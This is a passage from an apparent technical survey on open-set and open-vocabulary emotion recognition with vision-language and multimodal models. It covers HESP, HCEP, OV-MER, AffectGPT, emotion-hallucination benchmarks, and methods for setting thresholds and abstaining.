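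Other methods learn their negative prompts. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) trains a separate text encoder on text that puts phrases such as "a photo without" before the content of a caption, and also replaces the negative words with learnable vectors. *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) learns several negative prompts per class, using examples of known classes only. It trains these prompts to stay away from images of the known classes, but to be reasonably similar to the class's positive prompt and different from one another. Without the last two conditions, the negative prompts could all end up in the same distant part of the embedding space and be of little use for rejecting unknown images.

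CLIP handles the word "not" poorly. *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes this problem as the motivation for LSN, another method that learns negative prompts. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested models on 79,000 examples and found that the models often did no better than chance. The training data may be one reason. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7% of pretraining captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that those captions often don't match their pictures. Extra training helps only in part. In *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026), models that earlier researchers had trained on one kind of negation did worse than the original CLIP on another kind.

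The embedding of "This video is not happy" may therefore be close to that of "This video is happy". Systems that use such sentences need another source of negative information. The two main systems for emotions learn it from images and sound.

### HESP: prompts for video

Liu and colleagues introduced HESP (human expression-sensitive prompting) in 2024 with their open-set task for video. HESP keeps CLIP's encoders frozen and learns prompts for both text and images.

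For each known emotion, the text prompt consists of 16 learnable vectors followed by the emotion's name. The negative text prompt is a fixed sentence, such as "This video is not happy".

The visual prompt is a square of learned pixels, 56 pixels wide, on each frame of 224 by 224 pixels. HESP places it where CLIP's own activations mark the most expression-sensitive part of the first frame, and keeps it there for the whole clip. If $M$ is a mask with the value 1 inside the square and 0 outside, $V$ the original frame and $\delta$ the learned pixels, the new frame is

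$$V' = (1 - M)\,V + M\,\delta$$

Taken literally, this formula overwrites the most informative part of the face. But Liu and colleagues say the learned pixels start from perturbations of that area, so $\delta$ may keep some of the original.

The image encoder then processes each frame, and HESP pools the results into one set of features for the clip. This kind of pooling usually ignores the order of the frames, in which case a smile that appears and one that fades would get similar features.

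HESP also learns one artificial image per known emotion as a negative. These images start as random noise, and training moves their features away from those of clips that show the emotion. The system combines two sets of probabilities:

$$P_{\text{known}} = \mathrm{softmax}_k\big(\cos(f, t_k)\big), \qquad P_{\text{neg}} = \mathrm{softmax}_k\big(\lVert f - n_k \rVert\big), \qquad P = \frac{P_{\text{known}} + P_{\text{neg}}}{2}$$

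Here $f$ is the clip's features, $t_k$ the text features for emotion $k$, and $n_k$ the features of that emotion's negative image. $P_{\text{neg}}$ works by double negation, since a clip far from "not happy" is probably happy. If a clip's distances from the negatives for happiness, sadness and anger are 5, 2 and 2, happiness gets a probability of 0.91. A clip with an unknown emotion should be about equally far from all the negatives, which spreads the probability evenly.

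The joint training adds three losses. The first trains $P_{\text{known}}$ to give the right label and separates the features of different emotions. The second trains $P_{\text{neg}}$ and aligns each negative image with its negative sentence. The third trains the average, $P$.

Liu and colleagues tested HESP on AFEW, a collection of film and television clips with seven emotions, and on MAFW, which has 10,045 clips and adds contempt, anxiety, helplessness and disappointment. For the first two tasks below, they randomly split the emotions into known and unknown five times at each of four ratios and averaged the results. They compared HESP with a system that combines CLIP with ARPL, a general open-set method that learns a reference point for what does not belong to each class.

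| Task | AUROC, CLIP alone | AUROC, CLIP and ARPL | AUROC, HESP | OSCR, CLIP and ARPL | OSCR, HESP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFEW, 7 emotions | 0.516 | 0.546 | 0.644 | 0.202 | 0.417 |
| MAFW, 11 emotions | 0.537 | 0.538 | 0.648 | 0.217 | 0.455 |
| Both datasets, 7 basic emotions known | 0.593 | 0.575 | 0.681 | 0.150 | 0.437 |
| MAFW, 9 compound expressions unknown | 0.571 | 0.573 | 0.724 | 0.164 | 0.472 |

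The abstract gives relative gains of 17.93% in AUROC and 106.18% in OSCR. Both come from the first row and compare HESP with CLIP and ARPL. The AUROC rises by about 0.10, from close to chance.

OSCR more than doubled while AUROC rose far less, so much of the OSCR gain probably comes from better labelling of known emotions. When Liu and colleagues added text prompts on AFEW, OSCR rose from 0.202 to 0.353 but AUROC only from 0.546 to 0.577, which fits this explanation. Adding visual prompts then raised OSCR to 0.417 and AUROC to 0.644.

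The negatives also matter. With only the loss for known emotions, the AUROC was 0.556. With only the loss for negatives, it was 0.604.

HESP had the best AUROC and OSCR in all four tasks. Zhang and colleagues' method for photographs, which reached an AUROC of 0.909 on RAF-DB, reached only 0.553 on AFEW. The AFEW clips are clearly harder, and the same video methods also stayed below 0.61 on them. HESP's lead is useful, but its scores are too low for a system to rely on its rejections.

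### HCEP: text, video and audio together

A speaker can have an expressive face and a neutral voice, so adding sound and words to a system may introduce conflicting signals as well as more information. In *Hinting the unknown*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on HESP, extend its approach to images, sound and text. Their system, HCEP (hierarchical cross-modal emotion-interactive prompting), uses frozen CLIP encoders for text and images and a frozen wav2vec 2.0 for sound.

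It has two levels of prompts. The first level is shared across text, video and audio. This level starts with two learnable text vectors for the phrase "facial expression", and two small networks convert them into prompts for the image and audio encoders. The aim is to make all three encoders emphasise information about emotion, although the phrase refers only to faces.

The second level has a positive and a negative prompt for each known emotion. For happiness, the text prompts are the fixed sentences "This video is happy" and "This video is not happy". The visual prompts are learned images, and the audio prompts are learned sound waves of 80,000 samples (five seconds at wav2vec 2.0's usual sampling rate). HCEP passes all the prompts through the frozen encoders and joins the results into one positive reference point $p_k$ and one negative reference point $n_k$ per emotion.

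For a clip with combined features $f$, the system calculates

$$g_k = d(f, n_k) - d(f, p_k), \qquad s(x) = \max_k\, \mathrm{softmax}(g)_k$$

where $d$ is the ordinary distance minus the dot product. A high $g_k$ means that the clip is close to the positive reference for emotion $k$ and far from the negative one. The system rejects the clip if $s(x)$ is below a threshold.

The softmax removes part of the information that the negatives provide. The next table shows three invented clips with three known emotions:

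| Clip | $g$ for happiness, sadness and anger | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly happy | 5, −1, −1 | 0.995 |
| No clear match | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 |
| Closer to every negative | −1, −5, −5 | 0.96 |

The third clip is closer to "not happy" than to "happy", and the same is true for sadness and anger. It should clearly be rejected, but the softmax only compares the emotions with each other, so the system confidently labels the clip happy. The softmax loses the same information with ordinary logits. A threshold of zero on the largest $g_k$ would reject the clip, so it would be worth testing HCEP with the unnormalised score.

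The tests cover five settings. The baseline is ARPL with the same frozen encoders as HCEP, and "best other" is the highest score among the seven comparison systems, including the baseline.

| Setting | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, best other | AUROC, HCEP | OSCR, baseline | OSCR, best other | OSCR, HCEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAFW, 10 emotions | 0.653 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.502 | 0.561 | 0.629 |
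| CMU-MOSEI, 6 emotions | 0.543 | 0.575 | 0.631 | 0.329 | 0.362 | 0.424 |
| MAFW, 32 compound expressions unknown | 0.592 | 0.634 | 0.642 | 0.380 | 0.405 | 0.447 |
| OV-MERD, 236 emotion labels unknown | 0.509 | 0.544 | 0.600 | 0.271 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| MAFW and CMU-MOSEI combined | 0.636 | 0.727 | 0.775 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.518 |

CMU-MOSEI contains sentences from online videos by more than 1,000 speakers, and OV-MERD lets annotators describe emotions with a much wider vocabulary.

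HCEP ranks first in every comparison. Liu and colleagues report average relative gains over the baseline of 16.79% in AUROC and 28.49% in OSCR. The absolute AUROC gain averages about 0.10 over the baseline and 0.05 over the best other system. On compound expressions, HCEP leads HESP, which uses no sound, by only 0.008.

The MAFW dataset includes written descriptions of its clips. If HCEP uses these as its text input, some of its advantage on MAFW could come from a person's description of the expression, which a system in use would not have.

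The combined setting has the same weakness as speech tests that mix corpora. The six known emotions occur in both datasets, but the four unknown ones occur only in MAFW. If a third of the known test clips came from MAFW, a score that only identified which dataset a clip came from would have an AUROC of 0.83, which is higher than HCEP's. HESP's test with AFEW and MAFW has the same weakness.

### Which parts of HCEP help

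On MAFW's 10 emotions, adding the shared prompts to the baseline raised AUROC from 0.653 to 0.694. Adding the positive and negative prompts instead raised it to 0.745, and the full system reached 0.777.

Most of the second level's benefit comes from its negatives. The AUROC was 0.701 with randomly initialised negative features that don't pass through the encoders. Prompted negatives raised it to 0.767, and adding prompted positives raised it to 0.777.

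When Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed sentences with learnable vectors and left out the emotion names, the AUROC fell only from 0.777 to 0.764, so HCEP evidently doesn't depend much on the wording or on CLIP's understanding of "not". Small differences like this deserve caution, because the paper's main table gives an OSCR of 0.629 for the best number of shared prompts, while another test gives 0.581 for the same number.

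A larger pretrained model didn't help as much as the prompts did. ARPL with ImageBind, a 1.2-billion-parameter model that covers images, text and sound, had an average AUROC of about 0.684 on the same emotions. HCEP's encoders have about 246 million parameters, and it trains fewer than 10 million more.

Liu and colleagues also set a threshold so that the system accepts a chosen share of its known training clips, and found that values from 0.60 to 0.66 were close to the best. Setting the threshold this way needs no unknown clips, but they judged the values partly by how many unknown test clips the system accepted. A developer without such clips would still have to guess what share of known clips to accept. The same threshold also has different effects depending on the number of known emotions, since the top probability can't fall below 0.5 with two but can fall to 0.125 with eight.

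### More unknown emotions than known ones

HESP and HCEP use a slightly different formula for openness from the one above. With $K$ known and $U$ unknown emotions, it is

$$O = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{K}{K+U}}$$

These are HCEP's results at each ratio:

| Dataset | Known : unknown | Openness | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAFW | 8 : 2 | 0.11 | 0.801 | 0.546 |
| MAFW | 6 : 4 | 0.23 | 0.759 | 0.570 |
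| MAFW | 4 : 6 | 0.37 | 0.790 | 0.665 |
| MAFW | 2 : 8 | 0.55 | 0.759 | 0.734 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 5 : 1 | 0.09 | 0.649 | 0.357 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 4 : 2 | 0.18 | 0.633 | 0.415 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 3 : 3 | 0.29 | 0.638 | 0.446 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 2 : 4 | 0.42 | 0.605 | 0.477 |
| MAFW, compound | 10 : 32 | 0.51 | 0.642 | 0.447 |
| OV-MERD | 6 : 236 | 0.84 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

Within MAFW's single emotions, a higher share of unknown emotions hardly affects AUROC. OSCR rises because choosing the right label from two emotions is easier than choosing from eight. The ratio of 10 to 32 has about the same openness as 2 to 8 in the same dataset, but its AUROC is 0.642, compared with 0.759 for 2 to 8. The kind of unknown emotion therefore seems to matter more than the number of them.

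OV-MERD's unknown labels probably overlap with the known emotions, as compound expressions do. Most of its clips have two to four labels, and its vocabulary of 236 emotions probably includes near-synonyms of the six basic ones. If a clip were labeled "angry" and "irritated", it would be odd to count a prediction of "anger" as an error. The AUROC of 0.600 may reflect overlapping labels as well as failures to reject unknown emotions.

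### Are the unknown emotions new to the model?

In these tests, the researchers removed the unknown emotions from the labelled training clips but not from CLIP's pretraining data. Radford and colleagues collected that data, 400 million pairs of images and texts, using 500,000 search queries that included every word occurring at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. Those words surely include "contempt", "anxiety" and "disappointment". The data may also include stills from the films and series in AFEW and MAFW.

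Miller and colleagues avoid part of this problem by redefining "unknown". For a model like CLIP, they call a class unknown if it is missing from the list of phrases, whatever the training data contained. HESP and HCEP are reasonable tests of unknown emotions under this definition, which is also the one that matters to a clinic that wants its system to stop labelling contemptuous patients "happy".

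But the results don't show that either system can detect an emotion that was absent from pretraining. Liu and colleagues cite deliberately masked emotions and culturally specific expressions as reasons for their work. Web captions are less likely to name these correctly, so success with contempt is weak evidence that either system would detect them.

Pretraining also complicates comparisons between methods. HCEP and its baseline use the same encoders, so HCEP's gain over the baseline must come from how it adapts them. The original ARPL has no pretrained encoder, so HCEP's lead over it could come partly from CLIP's earlier exposure to the unknown emotions. That exposure is not sufficient by itself, though, since CLIP alone was close to chance on AFEW.

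To test whether a system detects an emotion missing from its labels, researchers could adapt Miller and colleagues' procedure by training HESP twice, once with contempt among the known emotions and once without. They would compare the two versions' scores for the same contemptuous test clips, so differences in dataset, lighting or actors couldn't explain the result. They would also have to check that the version trained without contempt still accepts clips of the other emotions.

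To test whether the system can detect emotions that are new to it, researchers would need to know what its encoders were trained on. They could first give the original CLIP the names of the held-out emotions and measure how well it identifies them. Then, using a model with a public training set, they could count how often each emotion appears in the captions and check whether the system is worse at rejecting the rare ones. If it is, the results for contempt and anxiety probably overstate how well it would reject unfamiliar expressions.

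The most direct test would be to remove every caption that mentions contempt, pretrain the model again and repeat the experiment. This would be expensive, and the training data would still include contemptuous faces with captions such as "a politician at a debate". The model would no longer connect those faces with the word "contempt", but it would still have trained on the expression. Testing on new recordings that were never online would at least ensure that the test clips themselves were not in the training data.

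## Naming emotions without a fixed list

HESP and HCEP can at best report that a clip shows none of the emotions on their list. Multimodal large language models take pictures, sound and text as input and answer in text, so they could name an emotion such as contempt without having it on a list. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how these models are extending the field from classifying emotions to explaining them.

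Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) define open-vocabulary multimodal emotion recognition in *OV-MER* as a task in which a model can give any number of emotion words for each clip. In one example, a woman smiles while saying that reading takes literacy but even illiterate people can enjoy a film. An older dataset labels her "happy". The new labels are humor, mockery and irony, which explain the smile much better.

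### How the clips got their labels

Annotators can't check every clip against thousands of words, so Lian and colleagues had models propose words and people correct them. The clips come from MER2023, a collection of Chinese film and television clips with six emotion labels, and most last one to four seconds. The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, described three frames of each clip, and SALMONN, a model for sound, described the voice.
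2. Four annotators corrected these descriptions, and four others checked them again.
3. GPT-3.5 merged the corrected descriptions with the subtitles and listed the emotions, working in both English and Chinese.
4. The annotators checked the combined list, again in two rounds of four, and could add words of their own.

The annotators' corrections could change a description substantially. In one clip, a man asks, "Why are you all looking at me like that?" GPT-4V described him as confident and friendly, with a slight smile. The annotators saw wide eyes, an open mouth and no sign of positive emotion, and his final labels are "surprise", "nervous" and "dissatisfied".

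A word stayed on the list if at least one annotator in each round confirmed it. To measure agreement between two annotators, Lian and colleagues divided the number of words both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.57 in the first round and from 0.64 to 0.77 in the second. Some of that increase was to be expected, because the second group started from a list that the first had already checked.

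Synonyms also lower this measure. For a man who asks "Huh? Which director?", one annotator chose troubled, focused and puzzled, and another chose anxious, worried and confused. The two sets have no words in common, although "puzzled" and "confused" mean nearly the same thing. All six words went on to the second round.

The instructions allowed GPT-3.5 to return an empty list if it could not clearly identify any emotion. But every clip in the finished dataset, OV-MERD, has between one and nine labels, so an empty list is never the right answer.

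### Comparing two sets of words

A model that answers "joyful" when the reference label is "happy" should get credit, so the scoring first groups words with similar meanings. By default, GPT-3.5 does the grouping. The alternative uses emotion wheels, which are charts with basic emotions in the centre and finer ones in the outer rings. A program reduces each word to its base form, replaces synonyms with a single word, and finds that word on the wheel. Across 12 models, scores based on GPT-3.5's groups correlated at 0.94 with average scores from five wheels. The wheels are cheaper and will still give the same results if OpenAI withdraws GPT-3.5.

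If $Y$ is the set of groups in the reference and $\hat{Y}$ the set in the model's answer, the scores are

$$P = \frac{|Y \cap \hat{Y}|}{|\hat{Y}|}, \qquad R = \frac{|Y \cap \hat{Y}|}{|Y|}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of predicted emotions that are in the reference. Recall, $R$, is the share of reference emotions that the model predicts.

Suppose a model describes the man above as astonished, anxious, worried and proud. None of these words is in his reference set of surprise, nervous and dissatisfied. But if "astonished" is grouped with "surprise", and "anxious" and "worried" with "nervous", two of the answer's three groups match the reference set. Precision, recall and $F$ are all 2/3. Answering only "surprised" would give a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an $F$ of 0.5.

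### What the models scored

Lian and colleagues tested 15 models. The table gives some of their results in percent, using GPT-3.5's groups and English descriptions:

| Source of the emotion words | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random basic emotion | 24.85 | 13.42 | 17.42 |
| Qwen-Audio | 49.42 | 31.04 | 38.13 |
| Subtitles alone | 54.41 | 39.84 | 46.00 |
| SALMONN | 50.20 | 45.92 | 47.96 |
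| Chat-UniVi | 53.68 | 52.50 | 53.08 |
| GPT-4V | 48.52 | 64.86 | 55.51 |
| MER2023's single label | 92.17 | 51.05 | 65.71 |
| Corrected descriptions with subtitles | 80.03 | 80.07 | 80.05 |

GPT-4V did best among the models, finding almost two-thirds of the reference emotions, but about half of the emotions it named were not in the reference. It may have had an advantage because it drafted the visual descriptions behind the labels. The last row isn't an independent upper limit, because the reference labels came from those same corrected descriptions.

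MER2023's annotators could choose only one of six emotions per clip, yet their labels scored higher than any model's answers. The annotators missed about half of the reference emotions, but the one they chose was almost always right. These models would have scored higher by reliably identifying one basic emotion than they did with an unlimited vocabulary.

For each model, GPT-3.5 combined the model's description of the clip with the subtitles before listing emotions. In seven of the 16 results (one model appears twice), adding the description of the face or voice lowered the score below the 46.00 from subtitles alone.

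Ordinary classifiers scored close to the language models. Lian and colleagues trained several on IEMOCAP's fixed labels and scored them with the emotion wheels. With the coarse groups of the first wheel, the best classifier scored 50.56 and the best language model 57.66. With the finer groups of the fifth wheel, the best classifier scored 44.11, slightly higher than all 12 language models in that comparison, which did not include GPT-4V.

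### AffectGPT and the MER challenges

These language models had no special training for open-vocabulary emotion recognition. *AffectGPT* (2025) introduces a model trained for this task, along with a benchmark and a large training set called MER-Caption, for which models did most of the labelling with some human help. AffectGPT combines information from its different inputs outside the language model rather than within it.

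It serves as a baseline in the MER challenges, a yearly series of emotion recognition competitions. According to Lian, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MER 2026*, the series began with basic emotions in 2023, then added open vocabulary in 2024 and written descriptions of emotions in 2025. The next table gives the organisers' baselines for the open-vocabulary track, not the competing teams' results. The 2025 figures come from *MER 2025* (2025).

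| Challenge | Best model without extra training | AffectGPT, human-checked labels | AffectGPT, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MER 2025 | 36.80 | 38.98 | 46.86 |
| MER 2026 | 47.38 | 59.54 | 60.27 |

Training on emotion data helps. The automatically labelled set has 31,327 clips in both years, while the human-checked set grew from 332 clips to 1,532. That increase probably explains why the human-checked labels nearly caught up with the automatic ones.

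The higher scores in 2026 don't show that the models improved, because the test clips and the scoring both changed. In 2025, the score was the average of a coarse and a fine measure, on which AffectGPT got 57.36 and 36.35. Models can answer with any word, but the 2026 score replaces each word with the basic emotion at the centre of its part of the emotion wheel, which reduces the answers to a short list again. If a wheel places contempt under disgust, a model that answers "disgusted" for a contemptuous face gets full credit.

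The 2026 labels also depend on earlier models. The organisers collected the words that the best teams' systems had predicted the year before, and annotators chose from these words. An emotion that none of those systems had predicted was therefore unlikely to become a label.

*AffectAgent* (2026) builds on AffectGPT by adding several cooperating agents and retrieved information, which raised the average score on nine datasets from 74.77 to 76.78. On OV-MERD+, a later version of OV-MERD, the score rose from 62.52 to 65.13.

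### Why these models still need to abstain

An unlimited vocabulary solves the problem of the contemptuous face, because the model can write "contempt". It doesn't help when a person has turned away from the camera and isn't speaking, because the model can still write "melancholy" even though no emotion word is justified.

A language model can also write "I can't tell", which a seven-class softmax cannot output. Whether it does depends on its training and instructions. Lian and colleagues asked each model for a detailed description and told it to "ultimately predict the emotional state of the individual", without suggesting that it could decline.

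The scoring also gives models no reason to abstain. An empty answer has a recall of 0 and a precision of 0/0. If the scorer counts that precision as zero, a wild guess never scores lower than an empty answer and sometimes scores higher. A model tuned to do well on this benchmark would learn to always name something.

In another track of MER 2026, annotators compared two descriptions of a person's emotion and could call them a tie. Of 1,000 pairs, the organisers kept the 380 on which annotators reached a consensus, then removed the one they had agreed was a tie. Qwen2.5-Omni, a model for text, images, sound and video, picked the preferred description in 78.89% of the remaining pairs. The result doesn't show whether the model would recognize cases in which people can't decide, because the test left those cases out.

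A third track comes closer to testing irrelevant input. The system must name a listener's emotion, so the voice and words in the clip belong to someone else. The baselines are ordinary six-label classifiers trained on clips of speakers. A classifier that used only the picture was right 60.61% of the time. One that also used the sound and words was right 57.94% of the time, compared with 80.98% on clips of speakers. It had no way to ignore the other person's voice and words, and it had to choose a label.

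### Tests for invented emotions

A "hallucination" is model output that the input or the facts don't support. *EmotionHallucer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models with 2,742 yes-or-no questions about emotions. Some questions are about findings from psychology, and others are about a particular text, picture, recording or video. Each question about a true claim is paired with one about a false claim, such as whether a speaker sounds angry and whether the same speaker sounds calm. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

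These are the results for three of the models, in percent. The last column follows from the other three:

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Both correct | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.41 | 68.15 | 45.06 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.81 | 63.46 | 18.65 | 79 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | 72.88 | 33.45 | 15.43 | 75 |

Qwen2.5-Omni and Emotion-LLaMA got both questions right less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing, because they usually gave the same answer to both. Emotion-LLaMA, which was built for emotion recognition, accepted two-thirds of the false claims. If a clinician asked it whether a patient looked afraid, a "yes" would be weak evidence of fear.

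Xing and colleagues also found that models did better on psychology questions than on recognizing emotions in actual inputs, so a model that can answer questions about contempt may still be unable to tell whether a face shows it.

In *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model makes up when it writes freely, which yes-or-no questions don't show. They split each answer into separate claims, such as "she frowns" or "she is angry". An automated judge checks each claim against the clip, and the score is the share of claims without support. They report that the judge's decisions closely match people's.

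The table gives the percentage of unsupported claims for five of the 19 models they tested on OV-MERD+. The last column also includes claims about first impressions and reasoning steps.

| Model | Facial expression | Movement | Voice | Final emotion | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-LLaMA | 40.7 | 77.9 | 40.0 | 36.8 | 35.6 |
| AffectGPT | 37.7 | 55.6 | 53.0 | 22.2 | 32.4 |
| GPT-4o (10 frames per clip) | 23.8 | 18.7 | No sound | 20.5 | 24.4 |
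| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 15.8 | 27.6 | 12.2 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8 | 12.1 | No sound | 15.8 | 14.9 |

Gemini had the lowest rate of unsupported conclusions about the final emotion, at about one in eight. The clips come from a dataset made for emotion recognition, so they usually contain some evidence of emotion. The rate could well be higher on clips with no visible face or audible voice.

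More than half of AffectGPT's claims about movement and voice had no support in the clip, compared with 22.2% of its conclusions about the emotion. A detailed explanation therefore doesn't reliably indicate good evidence. The two specialised models in the table made more unsupported claims than the general ones, but they also differ in size, age and design, so emotion training may not be the cause.

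The share of unsupported claims has the opposite bias to $F$. A model that makes only one safe remark, such as noting a smile, gets a perfect score on it, even if it misses everything else. Reporting both measures would make it harder for a model to score well by guessing or by saying almost nothing.

Zeng and colleagues also propose a way to reduce these errors. Their system writes several versions of each sentence, makes words associated with unsupported claims less likely, and keeps the version with the smallest share of such claims. This lowered the overall rate of unsupported claims for every model they tested and improved the emotion predictions. But the system keeps the best version even if it is still unsupported, so it has no built-in way to decline to name an emotion.

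### Confidence when there is less to see

Both tests measure false claims about emotion, and neither includes a question whose right answer is "cannot tell", so they give only indirect evidence about whether a model declines when it should. A study of video question answering gives more direct evidence, though not about emotion. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about events in videos. The model had to state its confidence from 0 to 1 and could decline if the frames didn't contain enough evidence.

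The system rarely declined to answer. At the most permissive threshold Ortiz reports, coverage was 98.7% and 23.6% of the answers were wrong. Rejecting answers with low stated confidence worked better, since a stricter threshold reduced the error rate to 9.4% at 63.7% coverage.

Ortiz then reduced the number of frames from about 18 to 6. The median confidence stayed at 0.9, and he concludes that the model doesn't recognize when it lacks evidence. This conclusion seems a little too strong. With the same threshold, coverage fell to 53.7% while the error rate stayed at about 9%, so confidence did fall for some questions, and the threshold still worked. Some of the questions could also be answered from a single frame, so the model had no reason to become less confident about those.

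Developers could run a similar test for emotions by hiding the face or muting the voice and checking whether the model's confidence falls. The open vocabulary complicates this because an answer that names several emotions can be partly right. A model might have good evidence that the man in the earlier example is surprised and almost none that he is proud. With a single confidence score for the whole answer, the developer would have to keep or reject both words together, so the model would need a separate score for each emotion it names.

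## Setting thresholds and abstaining in use

Even with a separate confidence score for each emotion, a developer has to decide how confident the system must be before it answers. For known emotions, the developer can try several thresholds on labelled validation clips and count the errors. But those clips contain no unknown emotions, because a developer who had labelled examples of another emotion, such as contempt, would normally add it to the list of known emotions.

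### Choosing a threshold without unknown examples

The simplest solution fixes the share of known inputs that the system accepts, for example 95% of the validation clips. This limits how many known inputs it rejects by mistake, but how many unknown inputs it accepts depends entirely on the score. With such a threshold on RAF-DB, Zhang and colleagues' method accepted about 55% of unknown faces and softmax accepted 92%.

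A developer can also start from an acceptable error rate. With the method Geifman and El-Yaniv present in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, the classifier rejects as many inputs as it must to keep errors among the accepted ones within that rate, with high probability. The method needs a safety margin because validation sets are limited. If 5 of 100 accepted clips are wrong, the true error rate could easily be 8%. The guarantee only covers data like the validation set, so it doesn't apply to contempt if that set has no examples of it.

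A third option is to treat a known emotion as unknown. For example, the developer leaves fearful clips out of training, checks how many of them the classifier accepts at a given threshold, and repeats this for every other emotion. The results can vary a lot depending on which emotion is left out, as PromptEmo's did on Oulu-CASIA, so the worst case is more informative than the average. An emotion missing from the dataset, such as contempt, could be even harder to reject.

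The most direct evidence comes from having people label a random sample of the system's inputs after deployment, including those it accepted. This takes a lot of labelling when unknown emotions are rare. If they make up 5% of inputs, a sample of 400 contains about 20, and an acceptance rate of 50% measured on those 20 has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

### When unknown emotions become more common

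Suppose a system accepts 80% of known inputs and labels 10% of those wrongly, and it also accepts half of all unknown inputs. If $\pi$ is the share of unknown inputs, the error rate among its answers is

$$\text{risk} = \frac{0.08\,(1-\pi) + 0.5\,\pi}{0.8\,(1-\pi) + 0.5\,\pi}$$

| Share of unknown inputs | Coverage | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 10% |
| 10% | 77% | 16% |
| 30% | 71% | 29% |
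| 50% | 65% | 45% |

The error rate almost triples when the share of unknown inputs rises from zero to 30%, but coverage drops by only nine points. A developer without new labels can see only the drop in coverage.

That drop does contain some information. If the rejection rate rises from 20% to 29% and the system treats known inputs as before, at least 11% of inputs must be unknown:

$$\pi \ge \frac{0.29 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} \approx 0.11$$

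This is the share only if the system rejects every unknown input. In this example it rejects only half of them, so the real share is 30%. A new microphone could also raise the rejection rate without any new emotions. If the score is no better than chance, as softmax often was with unseen expressions, new emotions won't change the rejection rate.

### Answering only the easier clips

Researchers have more evidence about abstention on known emotions. The speech systems in *Emotion Classification* (2015) rejected utterances when the systems' confidence was too low. *Feature Selection Enhancement and Feature Space Visualization for Speech-Based Emotion Recognition* (2022) reports accuracy above 90% on the acted speech of EmoDB and RAVDESS after rejecting about half the clips. The paper suggests that a psychologist could use such a system to find out when a patient feels emotionally high. That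 would work only if the system didn't reject most of those moments.

Sridhar and Busso (2019), in *Speech Emotion Recognition with a Reject Option*, tested two systems on natural speech from MSP-Podcast. One recognizes happiness, sadness, anger, disgust and neutral speech, and the other adds surprise, contempt and fear. They used two rules for rejecting a clip. The first uses Geifman and El-Yaniv's method to set a threshold on the softmax output. The second uses the difference between the two highest outputs, which can distinguish clips that have the same top output. For example, two clips might both have a top probability of 0.50, but the second-highest could be 0.48 in one, which is nearly a tie, and only 0.15 in the other.

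At 75% coverage, the F1 score improved by up to 25.71% with five emotions and 20.63% with eight. These are relative gains, so an F1 of 0.30 would rise to about 0.38 in the five-emotion case. The poster that Sridhar and Busso (2019) made for the study also gives the annotators' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) on accepted and rejected clips:

| Coverage | Accepted, five emotions | Rejected, five emotions | Accepted, eight emotions | Rejected, eight emotions |
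|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.264 | – | 0.268 | – |
| 75% | 0.277 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.245 |
| 50% | 0.290 | 0.265 | 0.284 | 0.250 |
| 25% | 0.308 | 0.263 | 0.298 | 0.256 |

People agreed less on the rejected clips at every level, which supports Sridhar and Busso's view that the system rejects ambiguous speech. But the differences were small. With five emotions and 75% coverage, agreement on the rejected clips was only 0.005 below agreement on all clips. Most of the classifier's uncertainty must therefore have other causes, such as gaps in its training.

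In a follow-up, *Modeling Uncertainty in Predicting Emotional Attributes from Spontaneous Speech*, Sridhar and Busso used Monte Carlo dropout to decide which clips to reject when predicting valence, arousal and dominance. They measured performance with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which is 1 when predicted and actual scores match exactly. At 75% coverage, CCC improved by up to 7.34% for arousal, 13.73% for valence and 8.79% for dominance. Valence had the largest relative gain but the lowest starting point. Their valence model had a CCC of about 0.30 in an earlier test, which a 13.73% gain would raise to about 0.35.

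The most uncertain clips were those with predicted scores near the middle of the scale, so the system mostly rejected speech with moderate emotion. Sridhar and Busso also tried rejecting an equal share of clips at each level of predicted emotion. This usually led to a lower CCC, and they recommend rejecting clips without this balancing.

That recommendation may depend too much on the CCC, which rises when the true scores are more spread out, even if the errors stay the same size. For example, if each prediction is the true score plus a random error with a variance of 1, the CCC is 0.67 when the true scores have a variance of 1 and 0.80 when their variance is 2. Removing clips from the middle of the scale increases the variance, so part of the gain could come from the choice of clips. The balanced version avoids most of this problem, and its CCC still generally improved as uncertainty fell,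 so the uncertainty estimates have some value.

Other researchers train a second network to predict confidence. *Confidence estimation for speech emotion recognition* introduces EmoConfidNet, which learns how close a clip's valence, arousal and dominance are to the typical values for each emotion. Using EmoConfidNet to reject predictions gave a higher F1 on the remaining ones than other methods did at the same number of rejections.

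These gains were measured only on known emotions. MSP-Podcast also includes clips of contempt, fear and surprise, so researchers could easily give these to the five-emotion system and count how often it answers instead of abstaining.

### Returning a set of labels

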